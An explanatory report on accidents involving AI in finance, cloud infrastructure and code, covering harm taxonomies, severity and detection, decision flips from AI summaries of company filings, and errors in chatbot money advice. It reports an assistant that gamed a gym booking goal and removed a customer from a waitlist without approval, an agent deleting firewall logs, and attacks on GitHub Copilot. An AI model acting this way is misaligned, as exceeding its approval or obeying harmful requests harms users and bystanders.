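# Accidents with AI in financial decisions, infrastructure configuration and production code

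## What counts as an accident, and how its severity is judged

Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, including code and commands, now summarise company filings for investors, advise people on loans and savings, change the settings of cloud servers and write software that paying customers depend on. This work sometimes goes wrong and loses somebody money or takes a service offline. Such harm is an accident with AI if it follows from an AI system's output or action and no user, operator or outsider intended it. Adversarial abuse is harm that a person intends, whether by misusing an AI system or by attacking one.

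Whether an event counts as an accident depends only on people's aims, so one of two technically identical events can be an accident while the other is not. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an AI program that installs security patches on a company's computers and has permission to write anywhere on their disks. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The program applies the patch and deletes the logs. If an honest employee had made the same request to free up disk space, the same logs would have been lost, but the loss would have been an accident.

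### Agents, credentials, production and staging

The patching program is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or move money. A model that only advises causes no harm until a person acts on its advice, for example by selling shares or pasting a command. That person may not check the advice first, but they have the chance to. With an agent, nobody has that chance unless the operator provides it, for example by requiring approval before any deletion.

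Such accidents can be small, as a notice issued by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) on 11 August shows. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant changed entries in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, a step that the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The Directorate calls this specification gaming, meaning that a system reaches the stated goal by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted.

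The damage an agent can do depends on its credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let a program act on a system. Each credential carries a set of permissions, and organisations often make these too broad at the start. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In software, the most important boundary is between production, the live system that customers use, and staging, a test copy where engineers try out changes. A bad command in staging may waste an engineer's afternoon, but in production it affects customers immediately. The boundary gives no protection if the same credential works in both.

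### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI harms more finely into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. It draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms.

In harm by design, the developer builds the system to do damage. *AI Deepfake Tools Bypass KYC, Fueling Financial Fraud in Crypto and Banking* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a darknet seller whose tool alters a face and voice in real time to defeat identity checks at banks and crypto platforms. In misuse, only the user has bad intentions. For example, state-sponsored hackers used ChatGPT for phishing attacks on cryptocurrency firms and other targets. In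 an attack on an AI system, someone tampers with the system itself. Security researchers found weaknesses in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that would let an attacker modify its responses or leak a programmer's data. That was a demonstration, and Hoffmann notes that most attacks in the database took place in experiments and hurt nobody.

AI failure, the first unintentional mechanism, covers errors, malfunctions and biased output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that runs a power grid, overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout. A failure of human oversight happens when the person responsible for catching an error lets it through, as when a reviewer approves a model's faulty code change because the last fifty were fine. In the case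 Hoffmann documents, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for British visa applicants as possible cheating. Two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests.

Integration harm is the least obvious of the six, because the AI system works as intended but putting it into a particular setting causes damage. GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored and shared, suffered a long outage in August 2026. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reports that the number of code changes saved there each month had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April, and that one component failed to scale with the traffic. The rise fits the growing volume of AI-written code, and the outage could have happened without any coding assistant making a mistake.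 The classification is debatable, however, because ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* lists a faulty scaling rule and client software that kept repeating failed requests among the causes.

Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. This count needs some care because the database relies on journalists, who favour striking stories, and because several mechanisms can act in one incident. Hoffmann also assumes that harm was unintentional when the evidence leaves intent unclear, so doubtful cases tend to be counted as accidents.

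### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that discussions of accidents and misuse focus on the last step in a chain of causes, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's attack. They added a structural perspective, which asks how incentives and competition made the harm likely. A risk is structural in this sense if changing any one person's behaviour would leave it much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

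Their main example is the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers would have helped somewhat, but they would have faced the same pressure.

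It is tempting to treat structural risk as a third box beside accident and abuse, and Shah and colleagues do list it as one of four areas, though they say that the areas overlap. The other three are misuse, mistakes (the AI system causes harm without knowing it) and misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent). A test that looks only at human intentions puts mistakes and misalignment together under accidents. Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with a co-author, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, and this seems the more useful reading for everyday cases. The Uber crash was unintended and it had structural causes. Neither description displaces the other. (The Australian guidance on agents also speaks of "structural risks", but means faults that spread through connected agents and tools.)

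### Does "accident" excuse too much?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected mainly to offering "accident" and "misuse" as the only choices. Krueger was writing about existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity, and expected such a disaster to come from reckless and negligent deployment under competitive pressure. Krueger argued that calling this an accident absolves developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did, and that "misuse" is no more accurate because it implies someone wanted the result, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

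Many of the replies disputed what "accident" implies. John Wentworth associated the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated, which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that removed blame, because it suggests that no particular person or firm was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less so. Olivier Coutu agreed with Krueger on usage and noted that road-safety specialists are dropping "accident" because it reduces blame. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would work better, because researchers who don't feel reckless will conclude that the warning is meant for someone else.

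Steven Byrnes argued that people need some way, whatever terms they use, to distinguish disasters that a system's operators wanted from those they did not. But he agreed that "accident" and "misuse" are poor categories for extinction risk. For example, two countries might each use AI to try to win a war and kill everyone in the crossfire, even though nothing malfunctioned and perhaps nobody acted maliciously.

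Half of the objection is weaker for banks, cloud servers and code, because thieves and saboteurs are common there and abuse is a real category. The other half is stronger, because negligence is also common and is easier to prove than in a forecast about extinction. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set home care hours for disabled people miscalculated them for more than 19% of recipients. People complained, but Hoffmann reports that neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. GitHub had expected demand to grow before its long outage. ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* recounts that the company began a tenfold expansion of capacity in October 2025, concluded by February that it needed thirtyfold, and had eight other outages in the month before the long one.

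A comment under Whittlestone's post borrows a scale from law. It runs from intent down through oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (the person knows there is a chance of it) and negligence (the person should have known) to accident in the narrow sense, which nobody could have been expected to foresee. In the wider sense, an accident is any harm that nobody intended. That includes recklessness and negligence, so the word doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame. Oblique intent is harder to classify. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that saved labour costs and left its workers with unstable hours and pay. Hoffmann classes this as unintentional harm because the company probably did not set out to cause hardship. But Krueger is right that a known side effect is not an accident, so the word fits poorly if a company learns of such an effect and carries on. "Accident"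 can still be used to say that harm was unintended, provided that anyone who uses it also says what the people involved knew beforehand.

### Loss, reach and reversibility

A careless command that stops a payment system does more harm than a deliberate theft of ten euros, so severity has to be judged separately from intent. It depends on the size of the loss, how many people or systems a single error affects (which engineers call the blast radius), and how far the damage can be undone. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) uses nearly the same three criteria, which it calls scale, scope and irremediable character, and keeps likelihood separate.

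Researchers who compare many incidents often reduce the severity of each to a grade. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 incidents from an MIT tracker that rates each one from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including financial and infrastructure harm. The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a scale whose top level starts at a financial loss of $100 billion or, for infrastructure, a collapse on the order of several countries without power. Most business accidents fall so close to the bottom of a scale like this that they can't be distinguished by grade.

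*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the thresholds in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration above 24 hours, two or more member states involved, and a financial impact above €100,000. Firms must also add together related incidents that share a root cause. This matters for AI because one model can repeat the same small error thousands of times, and each instance may look trivial. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has a much higher threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage.

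Gomez and colleagues also judge reversibility separately, in four stages: whether people have contained the harm, regained control of the system, restored its technical state and returned the affected society to its earlier condition. A company can complete the first three stages without achieving the fourth.

### Who noticed, how, and when

Detection raises separate questions about who noticed the harm, by what signal, and after how long. The GitHub failure was easy to notice because error rates reached about 20% for web requests and 50% for some downloads. ITPro reports that the company spotted the trouble within minutes, though full repair took seven hours and 47 minutes. The Arkansas error was a silent failure, which raises no alarm because the output looks normal or the system reports success.

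An invented case illustrates these questions. An online lender with 60,000 customers asks an agent to correct the formula for late-payment fees in staging. The agent's credential also works in production, and the agent saves a new formula there that contains a mistake. Over nine days, the lender overcharges 4,000 customers by €6 each. Every charge goes through, so the lender's dashboard shows only successful payments.

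| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Loss | €24,000 in overcharges, plus staff time |
| Reach | 4,000 customers, about one in fifteen |
| Reversibility | Refunds take a day; a few customers have already missed a rent payment |
| Who noticed | A clerk on the telephone line |
| By what signal | Three identical complaints in one morning |
| After how long | Nine days |

The case stays under the European thresholds for money and clients but far exceeds the one for duration. If the lender had compared each day's fees with the amount it expected, it could have stopped the error after the first day, at a cost of roughly €2,700 if the charges were spread evenly. A credential limited to staging would have prevented the loss. If the engineers knew that the key gave access to production and left it that way because a second key was a nuisance, they were reckless, but the event was still an accident. If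 a former employee had used the same key to raise the fees out of spite, the event would be abuse, even though every entry in the table could be the same.

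## Summaries of company filings that change the investment decision

An AI summary of a company report can be accurate in every sentence and still lead an investor to a different decision from the one the full report supports. Lee, Lee and colleagues call this a decision flip in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), and measured how often it happens with the disclosures of large American companies. A loss that followed from a flip would be an accident without an obvious warning, because the summary reads well and its figures match the source.

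One example comes from an earnings call, where a company's managers present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. Managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin described Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, as a fluid opportunity that they could not yet quantify. They had taken accounting charges on older programmes and warned that they could not rule out further problems. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarised this as "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" and omitted the warning. A summary by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept both the uncertainty about Golden Dome and the warning. A third model, given only one text at a time, rated the share neutral based on the full transcript and the DeepSeek summary, but bullish, or likely to gain, based on the GPT summary.

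### How the experiment worked

Lee and colleagues collected 297 earnings call transcripts and 300 sections of quarterly filings from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. Each section was the management's discussion and analysis, in which executives explain the results. A language model had to reduce each document to its 20 most material facts, with one bullet for each. The summaries were between 4% and 5% as long as the originals.

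Two small models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then served as decision models. In each run, the model read either the full document or the summary and was told to ignore anything else it knew about the company. It estimated the probability of three outcomes for the share price over the next quarter: bearish (a fall of more than 5%), neutral (a change of 5% or less) and bullish (a rise of more than 5%). Each model read every text three times, and Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities and took the outcome with the highest average as the decision.

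The decision flip rate is the share of documents for which the summary changes that decision:

Flip rate = (documents whose top label differs between source and summary) ÷ (all documents)

This leaves out shifts too small to change the top label, so Lee and colleagues also report the total variation distance (TVD). If P is the probability of a label after reading the source and Q is its probability after reading the summary, then

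TVD = ½ × ( |Q(bear) − P(bear)| + |Q(neutral) − P(neutral)| + |Q(bull) − P(bull)| )

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The factor of one half is there because probability that leaves one label must arrive at another, so the sum counts every shift twice. Two invented filings show how the measures differ:

| Text | Bearish | Neutral | Bullish | Decision |
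|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing A, full text | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 | Neutral |
| Filing A, summary | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.44 | Bullish |
| Filing B, full text | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Bullish |
| Filing B, summary | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Bullish |

For filing A the distance is ½ × (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.06) = 0.06, and for filing B it is ½ × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25) = 0.25. Only the decision on A flips, so the flip rate is 50% and the average distance is 0.155. The decision on filing A was close, so a small shift changed it. The summary of filing B did not flip the decision, but it removed much of the confidence in a gain, which could matter to an investor deciding how much to buy.

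### How often decisions flipped

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some decisions would change without any summary. When the decision models read the full source again, they changed their decision on 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. The two models' rates differed widely, so these are rough averages. When they read a plain summary by GPT-5.4-mini instead, the rates were 31.5% and 24.9%. Subtracting the rereading rates suggests that summarising changed the decision on roughly a quarter of the filings and a fifth of the calls. The average TVD roughly tripled, from 0.050 to 0.153 for filings and from 0.041 to 0.128 for calls.

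The result held with two decision models, with a flip rate for filings of 33.0% with Gemini and 29.9% with Claude. It also held when Lee and colleagues replaced the three labels with five narrower ones. On 150 of the documents, they varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullets. The probabilities moved less as the summaries grew, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate. Summarising a document in pieces and joining the results flipped about 30% of decisions for both kinds of document, but tools that shorten a text by deleting its least informative words flipped between 41% and 60%.

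### Lost caveats

Lee and colleagues used a language model to split the documents into single facts and label each one, to see what the summaries had left out. A headline fact gives the main signal, for example that sales grew by 8%. A context fact helps the reader interpret the headline, for example that a single large order caused most of the growth. The rest is boilerplate. Context facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. The drop was smaller for the calls, which are shorter, so a larger share of their facts fits into 20 bullets.

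When the missing context facts were added back to the summaries that had flipped a decision, the decision model returned to its original decision in 37% of the filing flips. Some of that recovery was not due to the context, because adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored 16% to 19%. For the calls the difference was smaller, at 33% against 19% to 27%. The labels are also not fully independent of the result, because the labelling model was told to call a fact context if removing it would change how the decision model read a headline. Missing context is probably one cause of flips, but not the only one, since 63% of the filing flips remained after the context facts were added back.

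*Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) shows how a risk disclosure can be lost when a model summarizes a company filing. Liu and Liu wrote one disclosure for each of 12 American companies, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching, and inserted it into text from the company's annual report. The model took notes on each segment of the text and then made an investment decision from the notes, which is a common way to handle long documents. The notes omitted the disclosure in all 24 short tests, where each text was only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and in all 12 tests with complete annual reports. The model had copied revenue, expenses and cash from the top of each segment until it ran out of room, so it left out the risk paragraph further down.

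### A tilt that depends on the model

The choice of summarising model also affects the decision. Lee and colleagues compared four models and found that some made decisions more bearish and others more bullish. On average, two models' summaries of the same document led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. An investor who uses one model to summarise filings for a whole portfolio may therefore make errors that lean the same way and don't cancel out across companies. The same errors could affect many funds if they used the same summarising product.

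Decision models tend to follow opinions in the text they read. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) found that GPT-5 agreed with a human analyst's rating in 87.4% of cases when they removed the rating from the analyst's report, and in 94.6% when they left it in.

### Comparing several summaries against the source

The repair that Lee and colleagues propose starts with a better prompt, with instructions to include the comparison, caveat or offsetting fact that gives each point its meaning, still within 20 bullets. Two different models each write a summary from this prompt. An agent then looks for claims on which the summaries disagree, searches the source for the relevant terms and reads the short passages around them. After at least four such checks, it picks the summary that overstates the source less or, if they tie, the one that covers more of the important passages. The agent may not rewrite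 anything, because in early trials its edits tended to damage the context that the summaries had preserved.

In the Lockheed case, the agent picked the DeepSeek summary. The GPT summary that left out the caveats was also written with the improved prompt, so asking for caveats does not guarantee that a summary will include them.

| What the decision model read | Filings flipped | Calls flipped |
|---|---|---|
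| Full source, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Plain summaries from two models, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary from the improved prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Agent's choice between two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

For filings, most of the improvement came from the prompt, and the agent's further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The full procedure cost about 3 cents per filing, against 2.2 cents for a plain summary, so price is hardly an obstacle. But about one decision in five still flipped, roughly three times the rate from rereading alone. The agent can only choose between two summaries, so it cannot restore a caveat that both omit.

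A more direct check is to also make the decision from the full source and compare the two decisions. Lee and colleagues describe a commercial forecasting product that does this. If the decisions differ, the product switches to the agent's procedure, and if they still differ, it goes back to the original document. This check gives up part of the saving from using a summary, but a firm that reuses each summary many times may still save overall.

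### Whether a flip is a loss

The main experiment does not show that a flip, meaning a change of decision, led to a worse decision, because it does not compare the decisions with how the shares later performed. Lee and colleagues did make such a comparison in the commercial product, which they do not name. They measured how closely its ranking of shares by predicted return matched the ranking by actual return in the next quarter. The correlation was 8.3% higher with the agent's summaries than with the full documents, and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries, so it was about 12.5% lower with plain summaries than with the full documents. This is the closest the paper comes to evidence of financial harm, but it reports only relative changes, and several of the researchers work for companies with an interest in such tools, including J.P. Morgan and BlackRock.

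The 8.3% gain casts doubt on the idea that the full document is always the right standard, and Liu and Liu offer a possible explanation. In a text of 2,000 tokens, a risk disclosure raised their main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. When they added unrelated accounting and legal prose around the same material to bring the text to 128,000 tokens, the effect shrank to 0.4 points, no more than the effect of inserting an irrelevant paragraph. The model could still state the disclosure's details correctly when asked directly. With a stronger commercial model, about half of the effect remained. So a model that reads a whole filing may give a caveat almost no weight, and some of the flips that Lee and colleagues counted could be corrections.

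The disclosure regained its influence when Liu and Liu first asked the model what the filing said about that particular risk, including the amounts, and then let it decide with both its answer and the filing in view. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the effect to 8.5 points, while pasting in the original paragraph a second time did little. In practice, though, somebody has to know which risk to ask about. The results also mean that asking an AI tool whether it found a certain clause shows very little about whether the clause affected its recommendation.

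The other large limit is that the decision-makers were small language models, not human analysts. An analyst who has followed Lockheed for years has the background knowledge that the prompt told the models to ignore, and might discount a line about Golden Dome without being told to, though someone new to the company or in a hurry might not. The experiment doesn't show how people would have decided. It also leaves out smaller firms, whose filings may differ.

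### How investors use such summaries

Professional investors already do what the experiment imitates. CAQ's *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026) reports a survey by the Center for Audit Quality, a body concerned with the auditing of public companies, in which 68% of institutional investors made moderate or extensive use of AI in their research and 41% regularly used it on quarterly and annual filings. The survey covered only 100 investors, each managing at least $500 million, according to Dunshee's *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (2026). *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, a digest of the same survey by the law firm Cooley, reports that 58% use AI to summarise parts of filings such as the management's discussion. A third mostly or completely trust what the tools produce, and another 54% trust it but verify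 it.

Checking an AI summary against other sources may not reveal that it left out a caveat. The investors' most common worry, at 67%, was invented or incorrect output. S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow* describes regular users of AI who check its output against established data sources and analytical frameworks. Looking up the numbers would expose an invented sales figure, but the investor has to go back to the filing to see that a correct figure has lost its caveat.

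Many investors who read an AI summary may not go back to the original filing. Brunswick, a communications consultancy, questioned 100 American equity investors in late 2025 for its *2026 Investor Survey* (2026). It found that 46% were now more likely to skip an earnings call or its transcript and read an AI summary, and 44% trusted AI summaries of financial content as much as those written by brokers' analysts. However, some respondents complained that the tools miss nuance and context, and 75% said they preferred going directly to a company's own material.

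Funds differ in how much of their research they give to AI. The hedge fund Minotaur Capital has 23 AI agents that cover about 1,500 companies and summarise their earnings releases, according to Finance News Network's *AI Unmasks Corporate Evasiveness in Volatile Markets*. With that many companies, a summary may be all that anyone at the fund reads about some of them. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that Citadel encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to form the investment case itself. A bad summary does less damage there because a person has already reached a view by other means.

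Findings on human readers are mixed. In one study, reported by TechCrunch and relayed by MIT News, investors who used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to summarise earnings calls earned higher returns than those who did not. An AI summary may also replace a worse one written by company managers. *To Remove Corporate Bias, Let Algorithms Summarize Earnings*, from the Texas McCombs business school, describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which managers' summaries were much more positive than those by an algorithm or an independent expert, and readers reacted more favourably to the managers' version.

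Two studies of whole markets are less encouraging. *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?* (Ko, Gao and Leung, 2026) reports preliminary findings that analysts' consensus forecasts became less accurate, and individual forecasts further apart, after Bloomberg introduced AI summaries of earnings calls. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) examined nearly 47,000 analyst report entries from before and after the data provider FactSet added an AI assistant in December 2023. The assistant does much more than summarise, and the data showed only whether a report cited FactSet, not whether its author had used the AI. After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources and appeared sooner, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The decline was concentrated among analysts with complex portfolios, small teams or several forecasts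 to revise on the same day. Xue and colleagues trained a statistical model on the same information and found no such decline, so the information had probably not become worse. More likely, busy analysts had more material than they could check and weigh.

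## Personal money advice and loan decisions

People who ask a chatbot about their pension or debts often have nothing to check the answer against, unlike an analyst, who can check an AI summary against the company's filing. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 49% of respondents had used AI in the previous six months to help with saving or investing. Consumer research by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that people mostly use AI to explain and compare, and rarely leave a decision entirely to it. But use is higher for investing, debt and tax planning, and one in five people who use AI for financial matters have uploaded personal financial documents.

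A model can give bad financial advice by getting a rule wrong, ignoring facts about the client that should change the advice, or giving weight to a fact that should make no difference, such as race. Anyone can catch the first error by looking up the rule. The other two rarely show in a single answer, so researchers have to compare many answers to find them.

### Wrong and missing rules

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports a test of 18 AI models on 121 British money questions, on subjects such as student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. Each model answered every question five times, which makes nearly 11,000 answers. The Indian business newspaper Mint describes the marking. An experienced paraplanner, a specialist who does the technical groundwork for financial advisers, passed an answer only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified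 adviser would consider essential. Randall gives the main results, which leave out one model that its developer had since retired:

| Models and questions | Answers correct and complete |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models, all questions | 43% |
| Easiest questions, with no calculation | 54% |
| Hard questions, with several steps and interacting tax rules | 12% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Paid models | 51% |
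| Best model (Claude Opus 5), all questions | 61% |
| Best model, hard questions | 33% |

Some models failed 99% of the hard questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

Mint reports that an investor who followed one wrong AI answer about a pension could have faced an unauthorised-payment charge of up to £17,500. Britain levies this tax on money that leaves a pension in a way the tax rules don't allow. The saver would probably learn of the mistake from the tax bill, after the money had moved. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* describes two more cases. One model generated a false rule that graduates can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad, when moving can raise the monthly repayments. A Gemini model wrongly answered that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect a borrower's credit score.

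Most failures were less dramatic. Randall reports that 37.1% of failed answers were incomplete in some general way and another 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance 2.3%. If each failure has only one label, about 32% of all answers failed because of omissions and about one in 29 because of invented rules. Excusing those omissions would put accuracy near 75%, but some are too serious to excuse. One free model advised paying off the debts with the highest interest first, which is sound arithmetic, but did not mention that in Britain unpaid rent or council tax can have far worse consequences than a credit card balance. A tenant who followed this advice could lose their home.

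Saturn has an interest in the result because it sells AI tools to more than 750 advice firms, which gain if the public decides that a general chatbot can't replace an adviser. Its marking standard suits regulated advice, but a good newspaper column on pensions might also fail it. So the 43% is better read as the share of answers a professional could have sent out unchanged than as the share that would have left a reader better off.

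Which?, a consumer organisation with no such product to sell, found the same kinds of error in 2026. Its researchers put 15 common questions to the free versions of five AI tools and marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy and for four other qualities. Average accuracy marks ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Because these are averages, they can't be compared directly with Saturn's pass rate. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist and sent the researchers to a pensions advice service that had closed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. When a question about travel insurance did not mention Britain, three tools gave information that was no use to a British customer, including how far back insurers check medical history.

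Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own tests with web search switched on gave different results. Google's objection is a good reason not to rank the tools on differences of a few points, but it doesn't excuse a tax rate that was well over a year out of date.

Wrong inputs also affected a test of chatbots' share tips. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked four chatbots to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index each month from April 2025 to January 2026. Both work for the Spanish securities regulator, though the paper gives their own views. They found financial misconceptions and outdated or invented data in the chatbots' reasoning. The chatbots showed some capacity to beat the market when a person with financial knowledge reviewed their answers and had the errors corrected,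 but a casual investor would find it hard to provide that supervision.

A customer who loses money by following a general chatbot's advice has little chance of getting it back. A British firm that gives personal recommendations needs authorisation, must make sure its advice suits the client and must keep records, and the client can seek redress. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, explains that general chatbots fall outside these rules. The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 did not propose to change that for now, but recommended that the regulator examine within three to six months how far people rely on such tools and what harm may result. Without the duties that advice firms have, a chatbot's developer has no file of complaints to search, and the same wrong answer could reach thousands of people before anyone connects the cases.

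### Advice that follows one answer on a form

Financial advice can be accurate about every rule and still be wrong for the person who gets it. An adviser has to consider both a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity to bear a loss, which depends on factors such as income, savings and how soon they need the money. A client who ticks "aggressive" on a questionnaire but needs the whole sum for a house next year is willing to take risks but has very little capacity to bear a loss.

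*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether language models fit investment advice to a client's circumstances. Ross and Lo generated 1,000 synthetic clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependents, risk tolerance, investment experience, time horizon, education and marital status. Many of these traits are correlated in real people. Older clients tend to have more savings, for example, so it is hard to tell whether an adviser responded to their age or their savings. Ross and Lo therefore chose values so that age, income and savings were almost uncorrelated. They gave each profile to four OpenAI models with a menu of 20 investment products, and asked each model to divide the client's money among the products and explain why.

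Nobody can read the decision rule directly out of a model like GPT-4o. Ross and Lo instead fitted a much simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, which predicts from the client's details how much the AI will put into stocks, bonds or cash. For each type of investment they tried two kinds of surrogate, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) and a form of linear regression, and kept the one that predicted better on clients it had not seen. The surrogate yields an importance weight w for each fact about the client. In a random forest, the weight reflects how much the prediction error shrinks when the trees split clients by that fact. With k facts, the share of fact j is

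s(j) = w(j) ÷ ( w(1) + w(2) + … + w(k) )

and the feature concentration (FC) is the sum of the squared shares:

FC = s(1)² + s(2)² + … + s(k)²

Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It equals 1 if a single fact decides everything and 1/k if all facts count equally. Two invented advisers show how it behaves with five facts:

| Fact about the client | Adviser A: share | Squared | Adviser B: share | Squared |
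|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 0.80 | 0.6400 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| Years until the money is needed | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Savings | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Income | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| **FC** | | **0.654** | | **0.225** |

Dividing 1 by the FC gives a rough count of the facts an adviser effectively uses. Adviser A uses about 1.5 of the five facts both advisers have seen, and adviser B uses about 4.4.

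For GPT-4o's allocations to stocks, Ross and Lo measured an FC of 0.780. The surrogate reproduced 88% of the variation in the model's recommendations. If it had predicted them badly, its weights would be poor evidence of the model's rule. Self-reported risk tolerance had a share of 88.2%, which squared is 0.778, so the other facts added almost nothing to the FC. Ross and Lo use the term heuristic collapse for cases like this, where a decision that should rest on many facts is reduced to a rule of thumb. Here the rule was roughly that aggressive clients get stocks and conservative clients get bonds.

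Ross and Lo put the weight of risk tolerance at 57–88% across most models. Their detailed results show that this range fits GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the newer models. The two larger ones relied on it less:

| Weight of risk tolerance | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
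| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Newer models were better, but more than half of GPT-5.4's weight for stocks still depended on one answer. Web search helped in some cases and made matters worse in others, and the model almost never searched unless the prompt required it. Search made portfolios more diversified, but with all three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. For GPT-5.4, the average similarity between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical portfolios. Ross and Lo also used two language models from other companies to judge how well GPT-5.4's written explanations fitted the client. These judges mostly rated the explanations written with search higher, or rated both kinds the same. A client who judged the advice by its explanation would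 therefore have thought search made it more personal, even though the portfolios had become more alike.

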